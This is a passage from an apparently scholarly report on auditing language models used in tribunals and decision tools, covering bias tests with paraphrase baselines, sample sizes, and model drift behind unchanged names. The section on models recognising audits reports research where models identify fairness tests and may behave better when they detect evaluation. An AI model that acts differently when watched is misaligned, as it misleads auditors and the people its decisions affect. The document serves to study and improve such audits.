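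Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both parties lived. The files varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, for a total of eight versions. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times.

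| Court | GPT-5 decisions that followed the expected law | Human decisions that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (fixed rule) | 100 of 100 | 10 of 13 |
| South Dakota (flexible standard) | 100 of 100 | 22 of 48 |
| Both | 200 of 200 | 32 of 61 |

Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or on the human judges. The results held when Posner and Saran told GPT-5 it was in an experiment. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the expected law every time.

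Paraphrase tests alone would also misjudge GPT-4.1. It always chose the law of the state where the parties lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Overall, it followed the expected law in half of its runs, which looks like guessing, but an auditor who tested only South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score.

### Where the law does not fix the answer

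Most of the apparent errors behind the human judges' low overall score of 52 percent come from South Dakota, and Posner and Saran are not convinced that the law there permits only one answer. The standard lists several connections to weigh, including the place of injury, and the official commentary says only that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there, which is a legal argument that an appeal court might accept.

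Without the South Dakota cases, the comparison is between 100 percent for GPT-5 and 77 percent for 13 human judges, a smaller gap with far less evidence behind it. But the South Dakota decisions can't all be explained by discretion. In 14 of the 26 that departed from the expected law, the judge wrongly treated the parties as living in different states, usually because the driver had moved after the accident. The legal test is where they lived when it happened.

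Other departures may have been deliberate. The judges applied the damages cap in 31 percent of cases, although the expected law required it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, and that the flexible standard allowed them to avoid this. Legal realists, who hold that judges decide partly on moral and policy grounds, often defend such departures because they prevent results that nobody would want.

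For this reason Posner and Saran doubt that greater formalism, meaning stricter adherence to legal rules, makes a better judge. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had also tested. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

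I think this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. People may prefer experienced judges for skills the experiment didn't test, such as assessing witnesses, and still want them to follow precedent as reliably as the students did. The human judges also never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. If sympathy influenced them, the losing party could not have known about it or challenged it on appeal.

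An auditor can test a model on Wyoming law without settling this debate, because the law fixes the expected answer to each version of the file. The auditor can write those answers down before running the model and treat any departure from them as evidence of an error. For South Dakota, the auditor can report that GPT-5 chose the parties' home state in 100 runs out of 100. More runs won't show whether the model is applying the standard faithfully or failing to use the discretion it allows, because that is a question about South Dakota law.

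A tribunal could make more of its decisions testable by publishing its position on the disputed changes, for example that a party's hardship counts in setting a payment schedule but not in deciding who is liable. Parties could object to that position before any case depended on it, and an auditor could then check whether the model follows it.

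## Testing for bias by changing one fact

A buyer's sex should not affect who wins a dispute over late goods, so it is a good fact to change in a counterfactual test. With a language model, unlike with the bail score, a different verdict may be due to the changed fact, the new wording or chance.

### One fact and several edits

Suppose the auditor changes the buyer from David Miller to Susan Miller. The pronouns change, and so does the title, from "Mr" to either "Ms" or "Mrs", and "Mrs" also reveals that she is married. The new name may split into a different number of tokens, and first names also suggest age and social class. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe such an edit as a compound treatment, a term from research on cause and effect. The edit changes both the fact under test and the words that express it, and the model may react to either.

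Descriptions that usually accompany a fact can add to the bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions with identical work histories. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 1 to 2.8 percent. The researchers then used the same descriptions in both versions of 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

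An auditor would have been wrong to attribute the whole gap to the applicant's sex. The descriptions still matter, though, because lawyers and witnesses may also describe women and men differently in real case files. A test that changes only the name would leave out that effect, which a statistical audit of real decisions would include.

### Gender swaps and paraphrases in medical questions

Yang and colleagues measured how much of a gender effect could be ordinary sensitivity to edits. They took 919 multiple-choice questions that each describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, leaving out those where the patient's sex was medically relevant. They then swapped all the gendered words. A small, 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions.

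On its own, the gender-swap result looks like serious bias. For comparison, another model reworded one sentence of each question without changing its meaning, altering about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. DeepSeek changed 14.1 percent of its answers after this rewording.

Each question therefore had three versions: the original, the gender swap and the paraphrase. Comparing both edits on the same questions matters because questions differ in how easily an edit changes their answers. To test whether the remaining 0.8-point difference could be due to chance, Yang and colleagues drew 919 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. They did this 10,000 times. In 27 percent of the draws, the gender swap changed no more answers than the paraphrase, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that this model is more sensitive to gender than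 to wording.

In a 70-billion-parameter model, by contrast, gender swaps changed 7.4 percent of the answers and paraphrases changed 6.0 percent. Only 3.8 percent of the draws failed to show more changes from gender swaps than from paraphrases. This model does seem to respond to gender itself, though much less than the 7.4 percent suggests.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under test. In another experiment, rewording 5 percent of the tokens changed 6 percent of a model's answers to one question, and rewording 60 percent of the tokens changed 14 percent. An auditor who compared the effect of changing a name with the effect of rewriting the whole file could make almost any name effect look harmless.

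Yang and colleagues then re-examined part of MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It used 100 patient descriptions and asked, for example, whether the patient could manage at home. The new analysis covered four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five ways of measuring change, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for the number of tests. All 5 concerned colorful language, such as exclamations and "really", in the smaller model, and none concerned gender.

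Subtracting run-to-run variation alone would not have been enough. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the original, but only 2 of those 14 clearly exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2.

The method can detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's. The method is less reliable for weak effects because 100 descriptions is a small sample, and because a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, which would raise the baseline and hide a real effect of the fact.

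### Effects too small to change most verdicts

A flip rate counts only changed answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most probable answer is still "yes" and the flip rate does not register the change. Yang and colleagues recommend measures that compare the probabilities directly, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k) / M(k)) + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂(Q(k) / M(k))

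P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit, and M(k) is their average. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no answer is possible both before and after the edit. It is about 0.02 for the change from 0.95 to 0.85. In simulations, such measures detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed.

They also helped to find a real gender bias. The researchers gave the model Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "professor" to that of "nurse") by about 0.5. This would take an evenly balanced biography from a 50 percent chance of "professor" to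 38 percent. Most biographies were so clearly a professor's or a nurse's that the shift made no practical difference.

In a tribunal, the same kind of bias would matter mostly in close cases. An auditor testing a commercial model that reasons before it decides usually has to look for this bias by counting verdicts.

### Counting the direction of the changes

Counting changed verdicts works better if the auditor records which way each one changed. The numbers below are invented and are for 1,000 cases, each run once in each version.

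| Edit | Buyer now loses | Buyer now wins | Flip rate | Net change in buyer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 70 | 70 | 14% | 0 |
| Male buyer becomes female | 110 | 30 | 14% | −8 points |

The gender swap changes no more verdicts than the paraphrase does, so comparing flip rates would not reveal a bias. But 110 verdicts change in one direction and 30 in the other, a split that would be very rare if both directions were equally likely. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, checks for this kind of imbalance.

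Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why flip rates are so insensitive. They ran a medical decision system ten times on each of 16 unchanged cases, and its yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7 percent of the pairs of runs. As with the measure in *JudgeSense*, a real effect raises the flip rate above this background by only the square of the effect, so a 10-point effect of the patient's race would add one percentage point. They conclude that a flip rate no higher than the background is not evidence of fairness, and recommend testing whether decisions shift in one direction instead.

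Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found effects of names by counting which applicant a model favoured when it gave different answers for two otherwise identical applications. They asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a telephone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications per model. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It chose only the White applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443, a net gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. A split this uneven would have been practically impossible if the names had made no difference.

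The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3 points, so a finding about one model may not hold for its replacement. Gao and colleagues treat the answers as deterministic because they set the temperature to zero. Hosted models can still vary at that setting, but random changes should fall equally in both directions and so cannot explain the gap. They also drew each name from a list, so a peculiarity of one name would largely average out. The names may still suggest different social classes, and counting how many answers changed in each direction cannot separate the effect of class from that of race.

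### Prison sentences in JudiFair

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind with judicial cases and explicitly separates instability from bias. The researchers built a dataset called JudiFair from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They identified 65 characteristics that should not normally affect a sentence, including the defendant's sex and education, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They changed one characteristic at a time to produce 177,100 versions of the case facts, and had 16 models propose prison terms for them.

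In this study, inconsistency is the share of judgments for which the proposed term changes when a characteristic changes. It averaged more than 15 percent at temperature zero. Bias is a systematic shift in one direction across many judgments, such as longer terms for men. The researchers estimated bias with a regression that compares versions of the same judgment, so that a serious crime in one file could not distort the result.

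With 96 tested values and a 5 percent threshold, chance alone should produce about five significant results per model, but 14 of the 15 models tested at temperature zero had significantly more. When the defendant's sex had an effect, models generally treated women more leniently. When rural household registration had an effect, it tended to lengthen the sentence. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts.

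The inconsistency figure has the same weakness as the unadjusted 14.9 percent for DeepSeek. It combines run-to-run variation, sensitivity to edits and the effect of the characteristic, and Hu and colleagues did not subtract a paraphrase baseline. The bias measure is much stronger evidence, because random changes should cancel out over hundreds of judgments. But if the same replacement sentence appears in every file, a reaction to its wording would not cancel out. Stating each characteristic in several ways would help rule this out.

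Some of the characteristics may also carry legitimate information. Hu and colleagues excluded crimes for which the law makes a characteristic relevant, such as occupation in bribery cases. But the level of the court was among the characteristics with the most significant effects, and higher courts usually hear more serious cases. A model might infer from a higher court that the crime was worse than the written facts suggest. That would still be a poor reason for a longer sentence, but it differs from prejudice against a group.

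Models with more inconsistent answers had fewer significant biases, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also reduced the number. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness hides bias. If so, a provider could get a better audit report by making its system noisier, without making it fairer. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, so the rates may not apply to the systems a court would choose today.

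### When the format matters as much as the names

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the way an auditor asks the question can determine the result. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

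The researchers combined each of 12 basic applications per field with 40 names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four. Including follow-up experiments, the study made 40,726 requests. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. The reversal did not appear either.

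An audit may find no bias because it is too weak to detect it, so the researchers tested theirs by planting artificial disparities in some of the triage rankings. The analysis recovered 0.48 of a planted disparity of 0.50, but could not clearly distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. In hiring, extra data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the aid study, but a penalty of that size could have gone undetected in lending and triage.

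Being first in a list of four improved an applicant's rank by an average of 0.11 places. In standardized units, this was about twice the largest demographic effect (0.094 against 0.049), although the data are too uncertain to show that the position effect is larger. An auditor who always listed White applicants first could therefore report racial bias in a system that favors only the top of the list. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by rotating the positions. In a tribunal that decides one case at a time, the order of the two parties' briefs could cause the same error.

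### When a model recognizes the audit

In some of the rankings, the models saw four copies of one application under names associated with different racial groups, and they gave all four the same rank every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, so these ties don't show how names affect a real choice.

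Vohra and Ravikiran then showed each model its earlier request and asked what it was for. For the four copies with different names, 89 percent of the answers described a test of fairness or bias, compared with 2 percent when the four applications differed in quality and zero when the model had seen a single application. When the question was multiple-choice, the models identified every transparent audit, but they also chose "fairness test" for 74 percent of sets without a demographic contrast. Offering the option evidently encouraged them to pick it.

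An auditor wants to know how the system decides real cases. If it behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, even a very precise result may not apply to those cases. The Volkswagen engines raised the same problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models detect tests, notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

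*Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values affect their answers. In one experiment, adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias for almost all the models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' own remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. The findings are compatible, because an explicit announcement may affect a model more than its own suspicion does.

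How the auditor signals a person's group may matter for a similar reason. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models' decisions shifted less in a person's favor when a name suggested their group than when the prompt stated it. Explicit labels may prompt more careful answers. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and the choice of cue affected the conclusions, including on legal questions. Passing a test with labels such as "the claimant is a Black woman" is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased on files that contain only the claimant's name and her own words.

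A court's auditor can avoid the most obvious signs of a test by sending each version of the case in a separate prompt, using a real file and the tribunal's usual template. Each prompt then looks like an ordinary case, and the model, unlike a judge, has no memory of the other version.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect whether claimants with one kind of name win 50 percent of their cases and otherwise similar claimants win 45 percent. The usual standard is a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For two separate groups of cases, the number needed in each is approximately

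n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near one half, and the 0.05 is the difference to detect. The audit needs about 3,140 decisions in all. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many.

Running every case in both versions usually reduces the number of cases needed. The auditor then needs roughly 7.85 × d / 0.05² cases, where d is the share whose verdict changes between versions. If d is 15 percent, about 470 cases are enough. If every verdict is a coin toss, d is 50 percent and the auditor again needs 1,570. Run-to-run variation therefore increases the number of cases needed to detect bias.

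The computing is still cheap, at about $1,400 for 3,140 runs, using the earlier estimate of $44 per hundred. Finding enough suitable cases is much harder, because a small tribunal may not decide 470 comparable disputes even in several years.

Running a few cases many times does not solve this, because extra runs measure those cases more precisely but provide no information about others. Suppose changing the name lowers a claimant's chance of winning by 5 points on average, but the effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten cases, the estimated average has a standard error of 15 / √10, or 4.7 points, even with unlimited runs. The auditor could easily find no effect, or one of 10 points, depending on which ten cases were sampled. With 1,570 different cases, each run once with each name, the standard error is about 1.8 points.

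Bellibatlu and colleagues had this problem in their own work. In an early experiment with only four medical cases, they measured background disagreement at 13.6 percent, and two of the six decisions appeared never to change. With 16 cases, the overall figure fell to 8.7 percent.

Repeated runs are the right method for questions about a single case. A losing claimant who wants to know whether her name mattered can have the auditor run her file 1,570 times under her own name and 1,570 times under another. This would reveal a five-point effect in her case, whereas McCleskey had no way to show such an effect in his. The auditor should use several alternative names, since one unusual name could produce the effect by itself, and should compare the result with the effect of harmless edits of the same size.

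### False alarms and missed bias

Testing many groups and outcomes makes false alarms likely. If a system has no bias, 36 independent tests at the 5 percent level will produce at least one significant result 84 percent of the time. An auditor who reports only that result could accuse a fair system of bias.

An uneven sample can have the same effect. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's follow-up experiments, rewording the instructions seemed to produce a rating gap of 0.32 against applicants with Black names, but the schedule had assigned those names to weaker applications. Once the comparison used the same applications for both groups, the gap shrank to 0.01. The equivalent mistake for a court would be comparing women's contract claims with men's when the women's files happen to contain less evidence.

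An auditor who uses a second language model to look for bias in the written reasons can also get false alarms. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether short texts supported a stereotyped conclusion about one of two people, then added typos and informal spelling. The models were far more likely to change from "neither" to naming a person than the reverse, by up to 120 to 1. A draft that quotes a claimant's misspelled emails might therefore look more biased than one that quotes a lawyer's letter.

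Small audits are more likely to miss bias, and their reports can easily make a missed bias sound like good news. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran a first study of four models on six patient cases and found no significant differences by race or sex. But their data could not rule out differences of around 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. They rightly describe the result as no detected difference, not as proof that there is none.

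Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, draw a more confident conclusion from a test of 11 models that included criminal sentencing and the merits of legal claims. They infer that the models' safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective, because changing names or other demographic details altered 2.2 percent of decisions on average, while harmless changes to punctuation or single words altered about 5 percent. However, even if demographic changes alter no more decisions than harmless ones, the altered decisions could consistently disadvantage one group. The lower rate for demographic changes is also odd, and suggests that one set of cases contained more close calls than the other. Running the harmless edits on the same cases and reporting which party gained from each change would make the result much easier to interpret.

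## Changes to the model behind an unchanged name

A tribunal can send its cases to the same model identifier for years, but the system behind that identifier can change because the provider chooses the software, settings and parameters. A bias audit describes the system on the day of the test, so its value for later decisions depends on what the provider has changed since.

### Version drift and product drift

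Facchini sorts these changes by whether the identifier still refers to the same model. In version drift it does, but the provider changes how it delivers the model. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's output. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 with the same parameters and a new safety filter. A stricter filter might make a model refuse to summarize graphic evidence in an assault claim, though it would have summarized the same evidence a week earlier.

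Product drift occurs when an identifier starts to refer to a different model or stops working. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. In the notation P(v | f, w, m, s), version drift changes the serving conditions s, and product drift changes the model version m.

A dated snapshot should protect a tribunal against redirection, but not against retirement or version drift. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a fixed version will stay the same, but even that doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

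### Early evidence from GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84 to 51 percent between the two versions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 percent.

The fall seems to reflect a change in how GPT-4 answered rather than a loss of mathematical ability. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in March GPT-4 supplied it, in answers that averaged 638 characters. In June its answers averaged 4 characters, and it called nearly every number composite, which was right about half the time because half the numbers were prime. A legal model might similarly start favoring one side if it stopped working through the arguments.

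The March and June versions were separate dated snapshots, however, so the experiment doesn't show a change behind a fixed name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing one. The researchers had a model play users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in long conversations with ChatGPT. Two tests of the same model identifier, two months apart, gave opposite results on whether harmful or helpful behavior predominated. It was a "latest" identifier, which OpenAI can point to a new version at any time.

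ChatGPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the programming interface as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offered the interface version for evaluating the website's model. If a judge types questions into a chatbot and an auditor tests the model of the same name through the programming interface, the auditor may be testing a different system.

### An audit repeated after a year

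Facchini ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Each model played a venture capitalist who reads a short startup pitch, decides whether to invest, and names an amount. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Each model judged each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model and pitch. The October round used six pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

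By September 2026, only one of the four original models was still available under its old name and by the same route.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice the company's policy states | Notice it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Shutdown set for January 14, 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google's gemini-2.0-flash | Shut down June 1, 2026 | None for stable models | 3.5 months |
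| Mistral's mistral-large-2411 | Retired May 31, 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Removed from the shared service May 14, 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Not known |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice period stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. Facchini also found that the published terms of these companies and of Anthropic guarantee neither a stable model nor a notice period for a specific model. The notice periods appear only in documentation, which a company can edit at any time. Anthropic's documentation promises 60 days' notice and says the company will preserve its models' parameters for as long as it exists. That would keep a later rerun physically possible, but it gives a litigant no right to one. The review did not cover private contracts, in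 which a court system with enough bargaining power might negotiate better terms.

The surviving OpenAI model no longer behaved as it had a year earlier. The table gives some of the effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations.

| Founder characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
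| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Female | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The advantage of having attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua fell from about 17,000 to 13,000 euros. The October column helps separate a lasting change from run-to-run variation. The elite-university effect moved by 0.10 in a year but only 0.01 in the following five weeks. The effect of being female moved about as much in five weeks as in a year, so there is no good reason to think it changed.

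Facchini tested nine such effects together. If nothing had changed, differences as large as these would appear about once in 200 repetitions. The evidence that any single effect changed is weaker. The 5,400 calls used only 36 names, six of them French, so an apparent effect of French names could come from just a few of them. When Facchini treated each name as one observation and corrected for testing nine effects, no individual change was significant. An auditor could say with some confidence that the overall pattern had changed, but not which bias had grown or shrunk.

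The auditor also could not determine why the answers changed. The saved prompts from the two September runs are byte-for-byte identical, which rules out a change in the questions. But OpenAI could have altered the serving software or defaults, or replaced the model without saying so, and the auditor cannot tell from the answers which happened. The records of the 2025 run don't include which model the provider reported using, so the only evidence that it was GPT-4.1 is the program that sent the requests.

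A single repeat run also gives little information about how much the results normally vary. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, though the model's name stayed the same. During the October run, the first fifth of the requests took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, so something about the service may have changed partway through. Facchini could not tell whether the new figure reflected a lasting change.

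Choosing an investment also differs from deciding a legal case. No rule fixes the right amount to invest in a language-learning tool, so a small change in the model can change the answer. GPT-5 applied Wyoming's accident rule correctly in every run, and a drift of similar size might not have changed any of those verdicts. It could easily change some verdicts where the law leaves more discretion or the evidence is balanced.

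### What successors inherit

If a replacement model had the same biases as the old one, an auditor could test the replacement in place of the old model. Facchini's results partly support the idea that biases carry over. The preference for elite universities was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. In October, when six models each judged six pitches, the preference was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations.

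The size and form of the bias were much less stable. The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got money, the gap in the average amount fell from about 30,000 to 9,000 euros. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds. In a tribunal, a bias against women could similarly move from the damages they receive when they win to whether they win at all.

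Three of the four comparisons between an old model and its successor also span a year, so they mix the effect of replacing the model with whatever else changed in that time. Facchini measured only the OpenAI pair on the same day. The successor's gap in euros was nearly twice the old model's, but the difference was not significant after correction.

Even the direction of a bias may not persist in later models. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, no later model shared GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for White names. This may be because developers have more reason to train away racial bias than a preference for Harvard. A finding about a successor is therefore weak evidence about its predecessor, especially for characteristics that discrimination law protects.

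### Detecting a change from outside

Repeating a full bias audit every week would be expensive, and a much smaller test can show that something has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some providers also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly with rounding, so the researchers average them over many requests. For two sets of requests, their measure is

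S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in each set, and n is the number of tokens. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly monitoring of GPT-4.1 would cost about 14 cents a year.

Chauvin and colleagues applied it every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. They compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1.0 in a log probability means the probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. If the probability of "delivery" in the sales dispute fell from 0.55 to 0.45, its log would change by only 0.2, but "notice" could become the more probable word. The rule avoids false alarms, but it could miss changes large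 enough to reverse a close case.

Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints the researchers followed. This is consistent with Facchini, because the change in GPT-4.1 could have come after the monitoring ended or been too small for the rule to detect. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A court that rents such a model from a host, instead of running its own copy, still depends on the host's software and settings.

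The test does not show what caused a change, and the companies explained little when asked. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. The test also requires log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. OpenAI's newest models do not return them while reasoning, so a tribunal that uses one of these models for reasoned decisions would need another method.

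Some methods detect changes to a model from the text of its answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the case where the user sees only that text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that summarizes a model's answers every hour. The researchers tested it by changing a model they hosted themselves. The monitor detected every change at the next reading except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 readings.

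Any such monitor needs a check against false alarms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. The researcher also trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful. Its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the researcher switched its reasoning off. A tribunal that lowered the reasoning effort to save money might therefore expose a change that earlier tests had missed.

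### Checking which model a reseller serves

A tribunal may buy a finished product from a software company that gets its model through an intermediary. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of different models. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent, and the resellers' versions scored about 37 percent.

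Zhang and colleagues caution that a lower score shows only that the endpoint does not reproduce the official service, and an unreliable connection could also cause that. A match with the typical behavior of a different model is better evidence of substitution, but it does not prove substitution or show that the reseller intended to deceive. The results also can't be extended to the other 14 resellers, let alone to a provider's own service.

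*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheap test that an auditor could run. It uses five trivial requests, such as choosing a number or a color, because models differ in the answers they give most often. The auditor first collects 1,000 answers to each request from a source known to serve the right model, then 50 answers to each from the reseller. Suppose the genuine model chooses the number 3 in 800 of its 1,000 answers, and the reseller's model chooses it in 30 of 50. If both were the same model, a gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

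With 250 requests, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time for each of four models the researchers examined closely, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents. It cannot tell a substituted model from the genuine one running with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty because honest providers also alter their output through undocumented settings and hidden instructions. It allows for a range of legitimate configurations and looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model.

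The test by Miao and colleagues also needs a trustworthy source to compare against. Once a model is retired, there may be no such source unless somebody saved the genuine model's answers while it was available.

### What providers disclose

Outsiders would need fewer of these tests if providers published enough about their changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored the public documentation of nine providers and seven companies that host other firms' models. They use "silent update" to mean a change to a system's behavior that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

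All nine providers offer identifiers with version numbers or dates, but only two publish a list showing which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months. Eight of the nine providers keep a public changelog, but these logs cover new models and prices much more consistently than changes in how existing models behave.

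None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety evaluation. A response may include a model name, but the provider supplies it and the customer has to trust it. The difficulty is only partly technical, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, which lets a user confirm later that it is the same one.

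Different companies may also serve the same model differently. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. An auditor might use that time to test a model its developer no longer offers. But the other company's copy may not behave like the developer's. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and most hosts do not say what numerical precision they use.

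Six of the nine providers also restrict benchmarking or have broader terms against competing uses that might cover it. A court could order a party to permit an audit, but these terms might make a university researcher hesitate to test a tribunal's model.

One person did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence. The study measures disclosure rather than how often models change, so a provider with a low score may have changed nothing, but its customers have no good way to find out.

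### New York's one-year rule

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may rely on an audit of an automated hiring tool for one year from the audit's date, according to NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces the law. An independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, normally using records of its past decisions. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and the date it began using the tool. The law does not require any particular response to a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

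The guidance counts the year by the calendar and does not mention changes to an underlying model. Suppose that on September 1, 2026, an employer audited a tool running on gemini-3.7-flash. Google's redirection to a different model took effect five weeks later. If the tool still legally counts as the same one, the employer could rely on the audit for almost eleven more months while the new model screened applicants. In Facchini's tests, the effect of an elite university was 0.41 for the original model and 0.61 for its replacement.

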